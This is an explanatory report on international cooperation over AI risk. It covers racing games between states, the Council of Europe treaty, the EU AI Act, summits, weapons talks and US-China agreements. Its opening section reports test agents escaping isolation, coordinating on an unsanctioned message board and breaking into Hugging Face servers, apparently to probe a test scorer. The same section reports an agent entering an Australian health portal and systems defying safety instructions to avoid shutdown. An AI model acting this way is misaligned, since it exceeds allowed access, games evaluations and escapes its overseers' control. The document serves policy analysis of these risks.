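# International cooperation on AI risk: game theory, military alliances and the pace of institutions

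## What problem would cooperation between states solve?

International cooperation on AI risk is the attempt by governments to work together to reduce dangers from artificial intelligence that none of them can reduce well alone. It includes common safety rules, channels for warning one another of accidents, limits on military uses, and proposals to slow or halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The states with the most to offer one another are also competitors. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel estimates that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China.

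### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got round both barriers. On 11 July they began running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By the next day they had taken credentials from servers in four regions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

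METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on OpenAI's premises. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, a figure OpenAI accepted as accurate, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. No person had ordered the attack. METR thinks it served mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

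The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. The company's staff reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events.

The timing is more worrying than the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, after telling the police, and attributed it to an autonomous agent system whose model it could not identify. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July. Its staff linked the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. Until then, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had broken in but could not tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

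Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so one government could deal with the matter. Australia had a harder case. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent on a research task entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for health statistics, and reached non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until September. Their investigation found that patients' confidential data had stayed safe, and on 10 November the government published 18 recommendations, including a duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. Australia can protect its portals better, but it has much less say over how a laboratory in another country runs the kind of test that led to this incident.

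### Which dangers cross borders

An AI agent with an ordinary task and too much access can harm any system it can reach through the network, without anyone intending it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave an example to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster: an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Misuse is deliberate, and both criminals and states can engage in it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation against French media, entertainment and education websites in which, Google's analysts believe, no person took part at any stage. Google named neither a group nor a state, and the evidence that the hackers spoke Russian consists of comments in the code, which is a weak basis for blaming a government. Google also reported that a China-linked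 group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. It counted 22 newly exploited software flaws unknown to vendors in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, but the count does not indicate how many of them attackers found with AI. The United Nations panel expects more people to misuse AI, because advanced systems may let novices attempt fraud, cyberattacks or misuse of biotechnology that once took skill.

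Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions do serious harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that such events are already happening, citing the agents that took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The July intrusion does not meet the stricter definition above, because OpenAI could stop the test runs once its staff understood what was happening. But they were slow to do so. One internal team had seen an agent use a message board in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. The United Nations panel judges that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and that some systems have violated their safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid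 being shut down. If people did lose control of a more capable system, the harm would spread across borders through computer networks, just as easily as the agents reached the Australian portal.

Military escalation is the danger with the least direct evidence. There is no recorded case like the ones above, so the argument rests on expert judgement. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an AI incident affected nuclear command and control, the leaders of both the United States and China should hear of it quickly. In July, Hugging Face could not tell for days whether it was dealing with an accident or an attack, but it only had to change its passwords and call the police. A military command with the same uncertainty might feel that it had to respond at once.

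### Why one state's precautions protect others

Many AI safety decisions have externalities, which are effects on people who had no part in the decision. After the July intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible and delayed its largest training runs. The delay held back OpenAI, while much of the benefit went to whoever the agents might have broken into next. A government deciding how strictly to regulate its own AI companies faces the same problem on a larger scale, because strict rules hold back those companies while much of the benefit goes to other countries.

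Suppose a state must spend 3 units on a precaution that prevents 2 units of harm at home and 2 in one other state. The precaution is worthwhile overall because it prevents 4 units of harm. But a government that counts only harm to its own citizens would be spending 3 to prevent 2, so it doesn't take the precaution. If both states took it, each would spend 3 and avoid 4 units of harm, a net gain of 1. With more countries, the loss from inaction would be greater, because each precaution's total benefit would grow while the part that falls within the state taking it would stay at 2.

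*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, 2024) gives four reasons for states to govern AI jointly. One is cross-border externalities. Another is regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move work to wherever the rules are loosest, so a strict state may lose the industry but still face the danger. The other two are that states differ in their capacity to govern and that their rules may be incompatible. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Dennis does not conclude that every AI question belongs at the international level, because cooperation is complex and costly.

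Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN panel, goes further, telling UN News (2026) that no country can deal with this technology on its own. That is plainly true of Australia but less obvious for the United States, whose government could reach most frontier development by regulating a few companies at home. Domestic regulation will reach less of the technology as capable models spread, though. OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. OpenAI has some interest in saying so, but the hackers Google described were already running some of their language models on their own machines, where no provider could cut them off.

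### Three games between two states

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The people or groups choosing are called players, their options are strategies, and payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A dominant strategy gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

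The precaution above creates a game between the two states. If the other state takes the precaution, a state gains 2 by doing nothing and 1 by joining in. If the other does nothing, a state loses 1 by acting alone and loses nothing by not acting. Doing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is that neither state takes the precaution, although both would prefer that both did.

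Now suppose the choice is about AI development as a whole. A state can hold back, accepting longer tests, tighter isolation and later releases, or it can race, speeding up for fear that the other will lead. In each table, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, to race alone is the best outcome and to hold back alone is the worst.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
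|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore dominant for A, since it pays more whatever B does, and the table is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both states race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. Good faith does not solve this, because even a state certain that the other will hold back gains 1 point by breaking its word. A penalty of more than 1 point whenever a state races would make holding back dominant, but someone would have to detect the racing and impose the penalty.

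The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, changes only the payoff for racing alone. It falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a careless winner suffers from its own accidents.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best reply to restraint is restraint (3 against 2), and its best reply to racing is to race (1 against 0). Neither strategy is dominant, and the game has two equilibria in which each state makes a definite choice, one where both hold back and one where both race. Which one the states end up in depends on what they expect of each other. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal at *p* = ½, so A should hold back if it thinks B will probably do the same. If it thinks B will probably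 race, it should race too, even if both governments sincerely want peace and safety. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random with even odds, but it yields only 1.5 points each.) The states lack evidence about each other, which inspections or openness could supply without any threat of punishment.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this model, the worst outcome is for both states to race.

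| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A prefers to race (4 against 3). If B races, A prefers to hold back (1 against 0). When neither state chooses at random, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one races and the other holds back. Each state would like to be the one that races, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop. If neither gives way, both race and get their worst outcome. There is again an equilibrium in which both choose at random with even odds, and it leads to a mutual race one time in four. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in chicken, so an agreement to hold back would need enforcement, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

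The games differ in their assumptions about how much a state would gain by leading alone and whether falling behind is worse than both sides racing. Analysts disagree about both, and so about which game, if any, the real AI race resembles. The tables also simplify by treating each state as a single actor that chooses once, whereas governments deal with each other repeatedly and private companies make many of the decisions.

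### Four forms of cooperation

Cooperation between states on AI can take different forms. A military alliance, such as NATO, is a standing agreement between states to help each other in war. Its members pool their strength against outsiders, but the agreement does not oblige rivals to restrain themselves. A coalition is a group of states that act together for one purpose, with or without a defence treaty. For example, a few chip-producing countries that jointly restricted their exports would form a coalition.

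In arms control, rival states each limit their own weapons in exchange for limits on the other's. Because neither trusts the other, checking compliance is very important. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. A regulatory treaty instead commits governments to impose common rules on the companies and people under their authority. Under the Montreal Protocol, also agreed in 1987, governments cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

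The right form of cooperation depends on the danger. Arms control agreements don't bind criminals, so dealing with criminal misuse requires common rules and police work in many countries. Accidents in private laboratories call for much the same response. A race between two governments is for those governments to resolve. An alliance might help its members withstand an attack or bargain as a bloc, but it might also frighten the state outside it into racing harder.

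The United Nations panel sees room for agreement because shared standards could help companies and countries avoid a "race to the bottom". It also judges that AI is already developing faster than the capacity to govern it. How much cooperation can achieve depends on what states stand to gain or lose by racing, what military alliances can add when the most important rival is not a member, and whether the institutions that would have to write and enforce the rules are too slow for the technology.

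## Which international rules and forums on AI already exist?

Governments have signed or endorsed dozens of documents on AI since 2019, but very few are binding. The European Union's AI Act is the only multilateral instrument that already imposes enforceable duties on the companies that develop frontier models. A treaty on AI also exists, but it has not entered into force. The rest are principles, voluntary codes, summit declarations and talks, though some of these have produced useful work.

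### A treaty short of ratifications

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. A signature signals support, but a state becomes a party only when it ratifies. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May.

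The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so the treaty cannot enter into force before February 2027. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, among them Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, so a few small countries could bring the treaty into force without any effect on the places where companies develop frontier AI.

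Parties must keep the use of AI by public authorities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to a Council of Europe summary, that includes assessing risks repeatedly, letting people challenge decisions made with AI, and telling them when they are dealing with a machine. Authorities must also be able to ban or suspend particular uses. For private companies, a party can either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act, Norway will apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

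The treaty's enforcement is light. Each party sets up an independent domestic oversight body and reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years. The conference can examine how well governments carry out the treaty and make recommendations, but it can't fine them. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave at a few months' notice.

The exemptions matter more for the rivalry between states. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided that those activities respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which agents break into public databases might meet that condition, but no court or conference has settled the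 question. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, said that the text was so broad and so full of caveats that its enforceability was in serious doubt. She singled out the national-security clause, and her concern is reasonable because governments largely decide for themselves what counts as national security.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives a procedural and a political reason why so few governments have ratified the convention. Ratification often needs a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. It would also start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually turn vague principles into definite expectations. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works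 mainly as a signal. Signing gives governments a reputation for supporting the convention and commits them to little, though under the law of treaties they must already refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose.

China cannot sign the treaty, because signature is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and non-members that helped draft the text, and China did not help. Once the treaty is in force, the Council could invite China to join, but only if every existing party agreed. Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022, has not signed either.

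### The EU AI Act and developers abroad

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without separate ratification. It has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the basic duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

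Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes such a risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what the developer must then do:

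- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

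Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the EU's rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names the American companies Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, alongside the French company Mistral. A Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. This gives the authorities someone to deal with.

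The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company that withholds documents or denies it access to a model for evaluation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if the model's developer breaks the rules.

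This gives the EU some leverage over dangers that originate elsewhere, but a developer can avoid the duties by keeping a model out of the European market. The Act also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory that trains a very capable model and never offers it in Europe may therefore have no duties to the Commission. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the EU has postponed other parts of the Act.

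### Principles and a voluntary code

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. They call for AI that is transparent, robust, safe and respectful of human rights, and a 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Nearly 50 governments adhere to them. China does not, but in June 2019 it endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text through the G20, a forum of the largest economies. The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more effect than the principles. It appears almost word for word in the Council of Europe's treaty and the AI Act, so governments at least share a definition of the term.

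The G7, which brings together seven large advanced economies and the EU, aimed its work more directly at developers. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which began during Japan's presidency in 2023, it issued a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that build advanced AI, including testing before release, reporting on capabilities and limitations, and security against theft. In 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme through which companies describe how they follow the code, and about twenty organisations filed reports in the first round. The reports make companies easier to compare, but no one checks them against what the companies do. China, which is not in the G7, did not take part in writing the code.

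### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed its declaration, which warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. The United States and China both endorsed it, a rare case of agreement on the danger. The summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

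The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. China took part in the summit but did not join the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU supported.

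The political consensus weakened in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the emphasis had moved from catastrophic risk to wider access to AI. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Broad support was easier to win because the declaration's main initiatives were voluntary and none called for governments to restrain their AI developers.

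The summits have produced one working body, an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government organisations that test advanced models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run joint tests of models in several languages and later of agents, partly to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The network can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and China, which has the second-largest AI industry, was not a founding member.

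### The United Nations and China's proposal

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for all its member states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its job is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Its preliminary findings on the concentration of computing power and the limits of safety methods appear above. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other participants, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Under its mandate the co-chairs write a summary, so delegates do not have to negotiate a text. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military questions.

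When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The panel has no such power, but the vote still matters because an assessment of frontier AI is more useful with the cooperation of the country that hosts most of the leading developers.

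At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A thirteen-point action plan released with the proposal stressed access to technology for developing countries, common standards and a leading role for the UN. It contained no binding limits on developers and no system of inspection. Three days before Li's proposal, the White House had published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. If China founds the organisation and the US opposes it, it might help developing countries get access to AI, but it could do little about a race between the two main AI powers.

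### Voluntary rules for armed forces

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to review new capabilities for compliance with the law of war, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, train personnel and test systems rigorously. They should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. An earlier version committed states to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed left this out. NATO has adopted its own AI principles.

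A second process, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started with a wider group. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not back it. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

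None of these texts was legally binding, so fear of legal penalties can't explain the drop from about 60 to 35. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead. His explanation is plausible, but changes of government and strained relations between Washington and its allies may also have contributed.

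### The talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on but may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Not every autonomous weapon uses AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, since a human operator chooses the target.

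International humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. But the law has no prohibitions or limits specific to these weapons. States have discussed adding them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

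Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the convention's review conference in November 2026 to open formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and several formal meetings were cancelled after Russia objected over procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

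Under the compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument and now have a mandate to write one, but the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 will still have a veto in 2028.

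Votes at the UN General Assembly show how much the consensus rule matters. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Because the Assembly decides by majority, supporters of a ban could use it, or a separate conference, to write a treaty without the opponents. Governments did something similar with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too.

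### What no instrument covers

| Instrument or forum | Parties or participants | Legal force | Military coverage | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Binding on parties once in force | Excludes defence; exempts national security | National oversight, reports, Conference of the Parties |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states; developers that sell there | Binding | Excludes exclusively military, defence and security uses | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
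| OECD principles | Nearly 50 governments | Voluntary | Not addressed | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code | G7 governments; companies that choose to take part | Voluntary | Not addressed | Companies' own reports |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | 28 countries at Bletchley; more than 80 at New Delhi | Voluntary | Not addressed | None |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members | Voluntary | Not addressed | None |
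| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Advisory | Excluded | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal | None as a proposal | Not addressed | None proposed |
| US-led Political Declaration | 58 states by November 2024 | Voluntary | All military uses of AI | None |
| REAIM summits | About 60, then 61, then 35 states | Voluntary | All military uses of AI | None |
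| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 parties | Undecided | Autonomous weapons only | None yet |

The binding texts on AI leave out military uses, which are covered only by non-binding ones. Even if the weapons talks succeed, much of military AI would remain uncovered, because the talks concern systems that select and attack targets. They mostly don't deal with AI systems that advise a commander, plan a cyberattack or analyse warnings of a nuclear launch.

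No instrument limits the development of frontier AI. No treaty caps the computing power that companies or governments may use for training, requires a licence before training starts or sets a maximum level of capability. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations triggers duties, but a developer that fulfils them may train as large a model as it likes. The Seoul commitments come closest to a limit, but the companies choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and the call to action from The Hague, but none of these documents commits either government to hold back a model.

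Countries also have no general duty to warn each other about an AI accident. Developers covered by the AI Act report serious incidents to European authorities. That reporting does not help Australia, which learned only months later that an agent had entered its health-statistics portal. The Council of Europe's treaty would require parties to exchange relevant information about risks, including those that arise in research, but only "as appropriate". Australia helped draft the treaty but has not signed it.

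No international body inspects AI development as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US government laboratory, suspect that it is too early for AI arms control. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, but researchers have no comparable way to show that an AI system will not behave harmfully. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change substantially while diplomats negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz point instead to confidence-building measures, through which rival governments share information about their military AI without agreeing to limit it.

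## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither government has promised to slow its AI development or published rules for how the channel would work. An American official says that at a meeting in November 2026 their leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but China's official account of the meeting does not mention this.

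### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in California the previous November. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but the White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on the Chinese AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

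In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. Two months earlier, China had declined to back the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained the same principle, so it probably objected to something else in that text. Neither government gave up much in Lima, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision. The commitment also left them free to use AI in everything that comes before the decision, such as analysing warnings of an attack, where an error could mislead the person who decides.

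### The September 2026 agreement

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) says the summit helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new consultation channels would achieve.

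On September 20, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, calls the September talks the first round of the AI dialogue and says the dialogue is led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both men also lead their countries' trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussion as part of the trade consultations.

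Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September announcing a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

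The White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Chinese officials have continued to call it artificial intelligence. Beyond this trivial difference in wording, the governments want different things from the dialogue. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Japanese-language report by China's state news agency, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed further talks with Washington but stressed the UN's central role in governing AI. Seven months earlier, the United States had voted against the membership of the UN's AI panel.

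When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". UDN reported that officials had set the next round for 27 November, eight days after the leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen.

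### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, but describes a plan to build "strategic stability" as agreed by both sides. The account does not mention military decisions.

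Bessent gave the American account in a television interview the next day. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes the commitment.

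The Lima commitment is much firmer, because each government published it and can quote the other's text. If a Chinese commander let AI run an operation, Washington could cite only Bessent's recollection of what Xi had agreed to. Bessent's recollection could still be accurate. Leaders may agree on more in private than their officials write down, and Xi's public call for human control is consistent with his account.

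Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of a single target, but in the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under that much narrower rule, an officer could approve an offensive and leave every strike to machines. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack, and Washington has not answered. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

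Human approval can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. Without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike, for example, has little time to question the recommendation. Liao also thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which makes it hard to decide where to set the limits.

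### How an incident channel would work

For a warning to reach the other country, a company must notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government. Officials must then judge whether the incident is serious enough to report and, if so, contact people abroad who can understand the warning and act on it.

OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead and OpenAI had taken as long to trace them, Washington could not have given Beijing a full warning any sooner, even if the law had required OpenAI to report at once. The channel would have been more useful in the other direction. As soon as the Chinese platform noticed the intrusion, Beijing could have asked whether an American company was running agents that might be responsible, and Washington could have asked the few companies capable of running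 such agents to check.

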